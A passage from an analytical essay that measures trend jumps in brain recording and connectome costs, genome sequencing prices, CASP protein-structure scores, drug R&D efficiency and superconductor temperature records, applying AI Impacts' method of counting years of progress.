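With 2026 as the starting year, the first row gives 2115 and the last gives 2052. If the starting figure of 10,000 were wrong by a factor of two, the date would move by one doubling time, at most seven years, whereas the choice of fit moves it by 63 years. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the whole field, puts the doubling time at roughly five years. That is a sensible middle value for electrodes, since it falls within Stevenson's range, and it implies a wait of 64 years.

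### Neuropixels and imaging

The best-known recent electrodes are Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with hundreds or thousands of recording sites and built-in amplifiers. Several neighbouring sites detect the same neuron, and software uses the overlap to tell cells apart. With such probes, the number of neurons recorded by electrodes grew from a few hundred in 2008 to several thousand, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

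If that is a tenfold rise in 17 years, the doubling time was about five years. The old 7.4-year trend would have produced a fivefold rise, so electrodes are about one doubling, or seven to eight years, ahead of it. That is less than the ten years AI Impacts required for a jump. Neuropixels probes continued the trend and perhaps made it slightly steeper.

Stevenson and Kording predicted in 2011 that researchers would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years, and researchers now routinely record hundreds to thousands. The forecast was good, but it is a weak test of the growth rate. Over 15 years, doubling every 7.4 years gives fourfold growth and doubling every five years gives eightfold, and "hundreds to thousands" is too wide a range to distinguish between them.

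Imaging is better described as a new curve. The number of neurons recorded rose from a few thousand in 2008 to about one million in a mouse in 2024. Imaging records hundreds of times more neurons than electrodes do, but it is much slower. The million-neuron recording took two readings a second, too few to catch individual spikes.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore multiply the number of neurons by the number of readings per second, capped at 200. On that measure, 3,000 neurons recorded with electrodes yield 600,000 readings a second and a million imaged neurons yield two million, so imaging's lead shrinks to about threefold. A whole mouse brain would need 14 billion readings a second, 7,000 times the imaging figure, so the gap is again 12.8 doublings. By neuron count alone, imaging is only six doublings short, or about 12 years at its recent pace. The larger gap is the better one to use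 for forecasts that depend on individual spikes.

The estimated growth in this data rate also depends on the period measured. The survey's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), puts growth at roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, or a doubling every 4.3 years. The full survey gives a hundredfold rise since 2008, or a doubling every 2.6 years. The gap to the mouse would close in 55 years at the first rate and 33 at the second.

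The faster rate may not last, because light scatters in brain tissue. Common two-photon microscopes can image 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres. Surgeons can replace the top of a mouse's skull with curved glass, which exposes an estimated 800,000 to 1.1 million neurons to the microscope. The record of one million already falls within that range. Further doublings will need deeper imaging or a different approach, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains, neuron by neuron, to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future. The 26-year figure is therefore better treated as an early limit than as a central estimate.

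Researchers still cannot fully record some small brains, even as the record for the number of neurons recorded rises. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and the best recordings capture around half of them. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, recordings capture less than a third when the worm crawls freely. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current software can follow.

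### What a wiring map costs

A connectome is a map of the neurons in part of a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Researchers preserve the tissue, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading.

The first connectome, of *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge traced it by hand, combining images from several worms. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, compared with about $100 in recent projects on zebrafish larvae. The cost per neuron thus fell 165-fold in about four decades, an average of 12% a year.

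The historical curve rests on only three projects, on the worm, the fly and the zebrafish, so it is hard to tell from the average whether the cost fell steadily or in one or two large steps. The kind of neuron being mapped also changed, and a fly neuron is small and simple compared with a mouse neuron. Schons reports that people need 20 to 30 minutes to proofread a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

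The size of the largest maps has risen much less evenly.

| Year | Map | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Worm nervous system | about 300 | Traced by hand |
| 2020 | Half of a female fly's brain | 25,000 | Done |
| 2024 | Whole brain of a female fly | 139,255 | Done |
| 2025 | Cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | about 120,000 | A small fraction |
| 2026 | Brain and nerve cord of a male fly | 166,000 | Done |
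| 2026 | Whole brain of a young zebrafish | about 140,000 | Under way |

It took nearly 40 years to get from a map of the worm's nervous system to a map of the whole fly brain, which the FlyWire project published in October 2024 after five years of proofreading. AI Impacts' method can't give a jump size for the early steps, because a single earlier record isn't enough to calculate an earlier rate of progress.

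Progress sped up in 2026. That year, a team led by Harvard and Princeton laboratories published a complete map of an adult fly's central nervous system (AZoLifeSciences, *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections*, 2026). In September, Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) announced the male fly's map, the largest so far by neuron count, after a decade-long collaboration between Google and the Janelia research campus.

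Unlike the fly maps, the zebrafish map is paired with a recording of brain activity, which researchers filmed before slicing the same brain. In 1979 Francis Crick gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, along with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of asking for the impossible. *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* (Chen, 2026) quotes the remark and reports matching activity to wiring for most neurons in the fish. The map is still a draft. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* project page puts the proofreading at about 35 person-years, which works out at roughly half an hour per neuron.

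### Why the cost could fall suddenly

Proofreading accounts for most of the projected cost of a mouse map because neurons are long and thin. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, can be 50 nanometres wide, and one millimetre of it passes through 50,000 slices of 20 nanometres each. If the software makes a mistake in one slice out of 10,000, it has a 0.7% chance of following the axon for that millimetre without an error. At one mistake in 100,000 slices the chance is 61%, and at one in a million it is 95%. Real mistakes cluster where a slice is damaged, so these figures are only illustrative, but the chance of success rises sharply once mistakes are rare enough, as it does in other tasks with many steps.

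In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it $7–21 billion. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adds $400 million a year for two years of aligning the images and tracing neurons by computer. Payne says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total, though these figures put its share between 86% and 95%.

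If software made proofreading free, about $1.1 billion of other costs would remain, so the price of the map would fall by a factor of 7 to 20. A hundredfold fall would also require cheaper imaging and tracing. Payne's organisation, the non-profit E11 Bio, expects to achieve that fall by the end of 2029, using more efficient software and light microscopes that cost a tenth as much as electron microscopes.

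Google's PATHFINDER is one of two methods that could cut proofreading. It learns what real neurons look like from thousands of human-checked examples, and it rejects implausible joins between fragments. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, to a rate of 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of human work, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours. At $10 an hour, the wage that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, that is about $74 million. Without the 80-fold gain it would be about $6 billion, close to the low end of the Wellcome estimate. This agreement gives the calculation some support, but it assumes that performance on test volumes carries over to an entire brain.

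E11 Bio's method labels neurons with protein "barcodes" that software can read. Each cell makes a random combination of 18 proteins, which allows 262,144 possible barcodes. Chemists swell the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, and stain the proteins in different colours. Software can then match two pieces of a neuron even if it can't trace the fibre between them. In a test on mouse tissue, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

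That test covered about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. In a whole mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, each barcode would belong to more than 250 cells on average, so the software would also need to use the cells' positions. Delivery is harder, because viruses have to carry the barcode genes into nearly every neuron, and a promising virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells.

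The *State of Brain Emulation 2025* summary projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At the historical rate, the cost would fall from $100 to only about $50 by then. A hundredfold fall would take 35 years at that rate, so achieving it in five would be a jump of about 30 years of progress, which AI Impacts would call moderate.

Some sudden fall in cost is plausible, since most of the cost is in one step that is largely a software problem. The finished maps do not show such a fall yet. Januszewski and Jain write that verifying and annotating a fly brain still takes years of human work. But most of these projects began before the new tools existed, so they are weak evidence against a fall. Better evidence will come from current efforts to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, about ten times the previous volume. If human hours per neuron drop sharply there, a forecaster should abandon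 the old trend. Imaging would then limit the pace, because twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to scan one mouse brain.

### Capacity and understanding

Recording more neurons and mapping brains more cheaply does not necessarily improve our understanding of the brain, and the field has no agreed way to measure that understanding. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard tests as one of the main obstacles to brain emulation. They scored existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them. Researchers have recently built benchmarks that test how well a model predicts neural activity, including one for the zebrafish, but there are no decades of past scores to extrapolate from.

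The number of simulated neurons is a poor measure of progress in modeling brains. A Chinese team has simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain contains, on about 14,000 graphics processors, but it had to guess the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells. By this measure the human brain would count as fully modeled, although nobody has a faithful model of a worm's brain.

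Stevenson and Kording offered a rare link between recording capacity and something closer to understanding by measuring how well models could predict a neuron's spikes. According to Musacchio, models that treated each neuron separately did not improve as researchers recorded more cells. In models that included interactions between neurons, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number recorded. If that pattern held, exponential growth in the number of recorded neurons would bring only linear growth in accuracy. Stevenson and Kording also expected accuracy to level off once recordings covered most of a neuron's inputs.

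Researchers have had the worm's connectome for 40 years and still lack a full emulation, which suggests that a wiring map alone may not be enough. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record, and that modellers mainly lack the data to set each neuron's parameters. The reply is fair, but it makes a mouse emulation harder to forecast. If wiring is not enough for the worm, a mouse emulation will also need activity data, which researchers can't collect from a whole mouse brain. Schons expects modellers to infer activity from structure and molecular labels instead, but calls that approach speculative. Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for how well it works.

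Schons nevertheless estimates that an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, could arrive in three to eight years. A convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s at a cost of about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The Allen Institute in Seattle repeated the three-to-eight-year estimate in May 2026, but this adds little support because one of the institute's researchers co-wrote the survey behind the estimate.

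Schons allows another ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which extends the human date to the late 2090s. These margins are appropriate because the dates combine a measurable fall in mapping costs with an inference step, and nobody can yet measure how well that step works. A fully proofread mouse connectome is a better target for a forecast because there is a record of past costs and everyone could agree on whether it was complete.

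## Biology: sequencing, protein structure and drug discovery

The cost of reading DNA has already fallen suddenly, while a similar fall in the cost of mapping neurons is still a forecast. In a contest to predict protein structures, the best scores on the hardest problems stagnated for a decade and then doubled in four years. Drug discovery's output per dollar fell for sixty years while its tools improved.

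### The cost of reading a genome

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has collected cost reports from the laboratories it pays to sequence DNA. The figures include labour, chemicals, machines and overheads, but exclude most of the later analysis. Staff estimate the cost of sequencing a whole human genome from the cost of reading a million bases, the letters of DNA, according to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 2026) gives the series up to May 2022.

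| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Average fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 82% | 5 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 16% | 4 years |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 | $562 | 11% | 6 years |

Until 2007 the laboratories used machines that read DNA in stretches of 500 to 600 bases. In January 2008 the series switched to a second generation of machines. Most of these read stretches of only 75 to 150 bases, but they read vast numbers of them at once. The cost then roughly halved every quarter for a year.

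The 2008 break in the cost of sequencing a genome looks modest when measured in years of earlier progress. Between 2001 and 2007 the natural logarithm of the cost fell by 0.426 a year. The first reading from the new machines, $3.1 million, was about 1.7 years ahead of that trend. The lead grew to six years by October 2008 and peaked at about twelve in the early 2010s. No single reading added close to the ten years that AI Impacts required for a moderate jump. The break was therefore a change of slope, which lasted about four years. By May 2022 the lead had shrunk to under eight years, because the cost was falling more slowly than before 2008.

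The size of the break also depends on whether cost is measured per base or per genome. In the year to October 2008, the cost of a raw base fell 104-fold, almost ten years ahead of trend, while the cost of a genome fell 21-fold. The genome cost fell less because short stretches of DNA are harder to piece together, so NHGRI assumed that laboratories would read each position 30 times on average, up from six. The genome estimates since 2008 are also for a different product, because they assume that researchers can line up the pieces against an existing human genome, which is easier than assembling one from nothing.

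A forecaster watching the new machines would have had some warning. Illumina (2025), the leading maker of sequencers, says they arrived in 2005 and that sequencing a genome on an early model cost around $1 million. In 2007, NHGRI's laboratories were still reporting costs of $7 million to $10 million, all from the old machines.

The cost of sequencing a genome fell slowly after 2011, except for one abrupt drop from $4,211 to $1,363 between April and July 2015, when laboratories adopted Illumina's HiSeq X Ten system. Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that the system's chemistry had hardly changed and that the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. This threefold drop was only slightly larger than the one in the first quarter of the 2008 break, but it equaled about six years of progress at the post-2011 rate.

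A single average over these periods predicted later costs poorly. Farmer and Lafond's estimate of the drift in sequencing costs, which averaged the slow years with the burst, implied a 67-fold fall in five years. The cost fell about fourfold between October 2013 and November 2018. The forecast would have been off by a factor of 16, whereas their formula gave a typical error of a factor of nine.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

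NHGRI's laboratories no longer lead the field, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single cost curve will replace NHGRI's. Forecasters now have to rely on companies' own figures. Illumina put the price of a genome at around $200 in August 2025. SanDiegOmics' *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform* compared that with $100 per genome on a machine that a rival, Element, planned to launch in late 2026, and $80 on one from Ultima Genomics. Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome in October 2026.

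On the 2001–2007 trend, the cost would have reached $200 in 2032 and $60 in 2035. But the $200 and $60 figures are sellers' prices for a genome run on a busy machine, and they may not cover the labour and equipment that NHGRI counted. Customers pay far more. In August, Human Longevity (2026), a health company, began selling clinical-quality genomes to the public for $599. So the $60 figure is weak evidence that a new burst has begun. The price that large research projects pay for a finished genome would be a better test.

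### A blind contest for protein structures

Cheap sequencing gave biologists a huge number of protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so researchers have long tried to calculate it from the sequence.

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested such calculations every two years since 1994. Laboratories that are about to solve a structure give CASP the sequence before they publish the result. Teams submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental ones. Because nobody can look up the answers, a good score is hard to get by overfitting or by luck. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues,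 2026) reports that CASP16, held in 2024, drew more than 128,000 submissions from 110 groups.

The main score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and measure how far each amino acid is from its true position:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If 20% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 40% within 2, 60% within 4 and 80% within 8, the prediction scores 50. Experiments have errors too, so even a perfect method would usually score below 100.

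Proteins that resemble one with a known structure are much easier to predict, because a team can start from the known shape. For the hardest targets, which have no such relative, the best team's median score never rose much above 40 between 2006 and 2016. In 2018 AlphaFold, a program by Google-owned DeepMind, reached about 59. AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 87 on these targets in 2020, and about 92 across all targets.

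### What the scores could have told a forecaster

A forecaster in 2016 who extended the trend in scores would have predicted little or no progress. The random-walk formula would have given the same forecast, with a small expected error.

CASP also tested how well teams could predict which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein despite being far apart along the chain, and these predictions were already improving. Knowing enough of these contacts makes it possible to work out the protein's shape. *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12* (Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues, 2018) found that the share of predicted contacts that were correct rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016. By 2018 the best teams had passed 70%, according to *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* (Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues, 2019). A forecaster who knew the 2016 result could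 have expected the structure scores to improve soon, but could not have known by how much.

By 2018 the protein structure scores had risen too, and the forecast for 2020 depended on how to interpret AlphaFold's 19-point gain. The 2020 score would be close to 60 if the gain was a one-time jump, or about 78 if it marked a new rate of progress. The actual score was 87, so the second forecast was much closer, though it was too low by about one year of progress at the new rate.

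In 2018 the next two teams, which also used deep learning, scored about 52, so they made roughly two-thirds of AlphaFold's gain over 2016. In 2020 AlphaFold's rivals were so far behind that forecasting the best result in effect meant forecasting one team's progress. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, by the DeepMind team (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), reports that the program's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method.

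### Ingredients that built up gradually

Most of what AlphaFold 2 needed had accumulated without a jump. The Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of structures, passed 50,000 entries in 2008, 100,000 in 2014 and 150,000 in 2019, with growth slowing from about 12% a year to 9%. Sequence databases grew faster, thanks to the cheap sequencing machines of 2008. Sequences hold clues to a protein's shape because when two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, and a program can detect this pattern by comparing thousands of related sequences. Computing power also grew steadily, and DeepMind trained the final network in a few weeks with a modest amount of computing power by the company's standards.

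The design of the network changed more abruptly. The 2018 program predicted distances between amino acids and then searched for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 used a new design that predicted atom positions directly. It was built around attention, a technique that lets a network weigh every part of its input against every other part.

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and trained it on smaller samples to test how much the number of known protein structures mattered. With 10,000 protein chains, under a tenth of the full set, it did nearly as well as with all of them, and with 1,000 it still roughly matched the 2018 version of AlphaFold. The Protein Data Bank held 10,000 structures by about 2000, so although the archive was essential, nobody could have predicted the timing of the jump from its growth. The retrained networks still used modern sequence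 databases and chips, so the test can't separate the effect of the design from theirs.

### Where prediction did not leap

Scores for predicting the structures of single proteins have hardly improved since 2020. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found a small improvement in 2022 and almost none in 2024, and they think most predictions now match experiments as closely as experimental error allows. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one team predicted the overall fold correctly for every target. Very large proteins remain harder. Only three of the 21 targets whose best score was below 90 in 2024 came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

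Other kinds of prediction have followed different paths:

| What teams predict | Progress up to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Leapt in 2018 and 2020, now near the limit of the test |
| Complexes of several proteins | Leapt in 2022, with room left to improve |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Partial success, with poor scores on three of eight targets |
| RNA | Poor unless a related structure is known |
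| Proteins that switch between shapes | One accurate prediction of an unknown shape in ten targets |
| How tightly a drug-like molecule binds | Poor |

Predictions of protein complexes improved sharply two years after predictions of single proteins did, when teams adapted AlphaFold 2 to complexes. The best predictions now score about 0.8 out of 1 for the contacts between proteins. Antibody binding is harder to predict, probably because an antibody and its target do not evolve together and so leave no matching mutations to find. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, has far less training data. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. Deep-learning methods were no better than older ones at predicting RNA structures.

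The last row of the table matters most to drug designers. Many drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein, and chemists want to know where and how tightly each candidate binds. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, placed about half of the test molecules to within roughly 1 ångström, far better than a popular older program. But most of these proteins were well-known drug targets with similar examples in the archive, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a benchmark in which such methods did much worse on new proteins. Predictions of binding strength put two molecules in the right order only about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings did not improve when the organisers gave the teams the experimental structures, so the ranking errors were evidently not due to a lack of exact structures.

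The organisers of the 2026 contest chose targets from these weak areas. CASP (2026) describes the 2024 results as suggesting a plateau and lists antibodies, RNA, drug-like molecules and shape changes among its priorities. The 2026 results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including in single proteins and antibody complexes. The team ran several prediction programs side by side and picked the best of their candidates. Rankings only compare teams with one another, so they can't show whether the plateau has ended.

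CASP doesn't test what a protein does in a living cell, or what happens to a patient when a drug blocks it. Yin and Wang's protein data are also about structures, so they don't help with either question.

### New drugs per research dollar

Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion dollars of industry R&D spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They called this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale and is steadier than any trend in the sequencing or protein data.

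The tools improved throughout the decline. Scannell and colleagues point out that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and that a chemist in the 1990s could make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as one in the early 1980s. They proposed four causes for the decline. New drugs have to beat old ones, many of which are now cheap generics. Regulators add safety requirements after each scandal and seldom remove them. Companies tend to solve problems by hiring and spending. And the industry overrates how well mass testing on isolated proteins finds molecules that will work in people.

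The ratio of new drugs to research spending counts a cure for a fatal disease the same as the fifth drug for high blood pressure. It also falls when companies spend more because a successful drug earns more, even if nobody has become worse at research. The 80-fold figure is therefore a poor estimate of lost skill, but these weaknesses aren't evidence that better tools brought a surge of new medicines.

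The decline ended after about 2010, when the number of new drugs per dollar began to rise, according to Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020) in *Breaking Eroom's Law*. They attribute the rise to better information about which proteins to target, a shift towards rare diseases and more flexible regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration approved about 23 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 50 a year between 2018 and 2024. Spending also grew, so the number per dollar rose by much less. The trend changed from steep decline to modest growth, and approvals had no jump comparable to those in sequencing or structure prediction.

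### Why better tools made so little difference

Much of the cost of a drug comes after its discovery. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) estimated that a company spends $873 million for each drug it launches, including the cost of failures. Finding and refining the molecule accounts for $219 million of that. If better tools made this part free, the industry would get about 1.3 times as many drugs per dollar. The gain would be about 1.6-fold using the paper's other total, which includes the cost of tying up money for years and so gives more weight to the early stages. The decline described by Eroom's law would have offset either gain in four to six years.

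Trials in patients are the bottleneck, and most candidates fail there. In the same estimates, only 34% pass phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works. Doubling that rate would raise the number of drugs per dollar about 1.5-fold, or 1.7-fold when the cost of capital is included, which is slightly more than making discovery free would.

A cheaper search doesn't fix this, because early tests are poor guides to what happens in people. Screening ten times as many molecules against the wrong protein just produces more failures. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models the trade-off and finds that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the result in patients by 0.1 could be worth as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many candidates. Researchers may not notice an improvement that small, whereas they can easily count the molecules they have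 tested.

Sequencing may be the exception, because it helps companies choose the right protein to target. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval if human genetics linked its target to the disease. But many diseases have no target with strong genetic support, and each new drug still has to go through trials, so the benefit arrives gradually.

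Delay weakens the evidence about AlphaFold much more. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 to the public in July 2021, and a new drug usually takes more than ten years to go from idea to approval. Drugs that began with its predictions would mostly reach patients in the 2030s, so approvals in 2026 can't show whether it helped.

Prediction made the clearest jump of the three levels, though only for protein structures. Sequencing, the tool, improved rapidly for four years and then more slowly, while therapy has not jumped. Forecasters who expect therapy to follow could watch the share of drugs that pass phase II, which would rise years before the number of approvals.

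## Materials: superconductors, batteries and solar cells

The highest known temperature at which a material superconducts rose slowly for 75 years, then more than tripled within 18 months. That jump was as sharp as the one in scores for predicting protein structures. Batteries and solar cells have improved far more evenly.

### Seventy-five years of slow progress

A superconductor loses its resistance only below its transition temperature, measured in kelvins (K), or degrees above absolute zero. Room temperature is about 295 K, and liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant, boils at 77 K. In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury superconducts at 4.2 K. By 1973 the record was 23.2 K, a gain of less than 20 K in more than six decades (Chu, Deng and Lv, 2015, *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors*).

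Theory gave little reason to expect much more. According to the standard theory of 1957, called BCS after its three authors, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs, and the pairs flow without resistance. In its simplest form,

transition temperature = 1.14 × Θ × e^(−1/(N × V))

Here Θ is a temperature that reflects how fast the atoms vibrate, N measures how many electrons can pair, and V is the strength of the attraction between them. If Θ is 300 K, the material superconducts below 12 K when N × V is 0.3 and below 28 K when N × V is 0.4. In the formula, increasing any of the three quantities raises this limit, but Chu and colleagues explain that the quantities conflict. Atoms in hard materials vibrate fast, but the attraction between electrons tends to be weak, and raising N or V too far can make the crystal change structure or collapse.

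In 1972 the physicists Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson predicted a limit of around 30 K on the superconducting transition temperature, according to *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007). Other theorists immediately disputed their argument, but it became popular. In *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors*, Sadovskii (2025) recalls a common belief by 1986 that vibrations could not produce superconductivity above 30–40 K. The trend was consistent with the theory, since at the average rate since 1911 the record would have reached 30 K in about 1995.

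### The jump of 1987

The table gives the main records at ordinary pressure.

| Year | Material | Transition temperature (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 |
| 1973 | Niobium and germanium | 23.2 |
| 1986 | Lanthanum-barium-copper ceramic | 35 |
| 1987 | Yttrium-barium-copper ceramic (YBCO) | 93 |
| January 1988 | Bismuth-based copper ceramic | 110 |
| February 1988 | Thallium-based copper ceramic | 125 |
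| 1993 | Mercury-based copper ceramic | 133 |
| 2026 | The 1993 ceramic after a pressure treatment | 151 |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* estimates that YBCO put the record 140 years ahead of its previous trend. The record had risen from 4.2 K in 1911 to 35 K in 1986, or 0.41 K a year. One year later, YBCO raised it by 58 K, which would have taken about 141 years at that rate.

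If the forecaster assumes a constant percentage growth rate instead, the jump shrinks to about 34 years. The record rose from 4.2 K to 35 K in 75 years, or 2.9% a year, and at that rate it would have taken 35 years to go from 35 K to 93 K. AI Impacts would call a jump of 140 years large and one of 34 years moderate.

The straight line is the better baseline because it fits the earlier records more closely. A straight line from the 1911 record to the 1973 record gives 13 K for 1941, while constant percentage growth between the same records gives less than 10 K. The actual record that year was 16 K. Progress before 1986 was slowing in percentage terms, so the larger figure is easier to defend.

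### Was the 1986 discovery a warning?

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, of IBM's laboratory in Zurich, reported a ceramic that superconducts at up to 35 K in September 1986, after a search begun in 1983. It came 26 years earlier than a straight-line extension of the 1911 to 1973 trend would predict, but only two years earlier than an extension that assumes constant percentage growth. Niobium nitride had been 14 years early in 1941, and slow progress had followed. The temperature alone therefore gave a forecaster no strong reason to expect a much larger jump within months.

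The material was better evidence. Most oxides are insulators, so an oxide that superconducted at a record temperature pointed to a family of compounds that few people had searched. But the field had seen many false alarms, and the paper lacked magnetic data, which are an important check on a drop in resistance because superconductors expel magnetic fields. The paper's title began with the word "Possible", and the paper attracted little attention until early December, when groups from Houston and Tokyo said at a meeting in Boston that they had reproduced the result. The Tokyo group also had magnetic evidence.

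The Houston group, led by Ching-Wu Chu, then raised the ceramic's transition temperature to 52 K by squeezing it. The transition temperature rose with pressure more than ten times as fast as in ordinary superconducting alloys. This suggested replacing some of the atoms with smaller ones, which would compress the crystal from within. Chu's group also saw brief signs of superconductivity near 70 K in some samples. On 29 January 1987 Chu's former student Maw-Kuen Wu, in Alabama, found the 93 K transition in a ceramic containing yttrium, a smaller atom than lanthanum.

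The warning was usable, but it lasted only about eight weeks, and forecasters could not tell from it how far the record would rise. In *The Search for Higher Tc in Houston* (2017), Chu recalls telling Müller in December 1986 that 77 K was within reach, which Müller later admitted he had found over-optimistic. A forecaster who followed the work closely should have raised their estimate of the chance of another jump that winter, but even Müller, a discoverer of the new family, did not expect 93 K.

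The next forecast also failed. Late in 1987 a physicist at an industrial laboratory told the *Wall Street Journal* that researchers had already spent more hours on the ceramics than on all earlier superconductors in 75 years, and argued that any ceramic that worked above the 90 K range would have turned up by then. The 110 K bismuth ceramic appeared within weeks, and the thallium ceramic a month later. There had been a clue in the summer of 1987, when two groups reported a bismuth ceramic that superconducted at only 8 K. Chu and colleagues think that more attention to it could have brought the 110 K discovery forward by at least half a year. Studying a poor early member of a new family can therefore matter more than testing the record holder again.

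### Thirty-three years at 133 K

The record transition temperature at ordinary pressure did not rise between 1993 and March 2026. In *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) describe squeezing tiny crystals of the mercury-based ceramic between diamonds at 100,000 to 300,000 times atmospheric pressure, which raises its transition temperature above 150 K. They cooled the crystals to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure. The crystals kept most of the increase, and the best one had a transition temperature of 151 K at ordinary pressure.

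The new record is fragile. The samples were about a tenth of a millimetre across, and 151 K is the temperature at which resistance begins to drop steeply. Science News (2026) calls the findings credible but notes that the study did not confirm zero resistance. One sample's transition temperature fell from 147 K to 143 K after the sample warmed to room temperature, and was about 140 K once it was out of the press. Deng and colleagues also saw a sign of superconductivity at 172 K but could not reproduce it.

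AI Impacts estimated that the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 K a year during the boom that began with the ceramics. Extending that rate from 1993 would have predicted 321 K for 2026. The earlier rate of 0.41 K a year would have predicted 147 K, which is close to the actual record. The record therefore seems to have jumped and then returned to its earlier pace, but the close match depends on a single fragile result. A year before, the record was 13 K below what the earlier rate predicted.

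### Records under pressure

The record superconducting temperature at any pressure kept rising. The mercury ceramic reached 164 K under pressure in the 1990s, and hydrogen-rich compounds later surpassed it.

| Year | Compound | Transition temperature (K) | Pressure (millions of atmospheres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Hydrogen sulfide | 203 | 1.5 |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | 250 | 1.7 |
| 2025 | Lanthanum-scandium hydride | 298 | 2.6 |

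The first two records come from Physics Magazine. For the third, *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports thirteen reproducible runs, zero resistance in two samples and a transition that moves to lower temperatures in a magnetic field. The samples were too small to test directly whether they expel a magnetic field, so the evidence is strong but incomplete.

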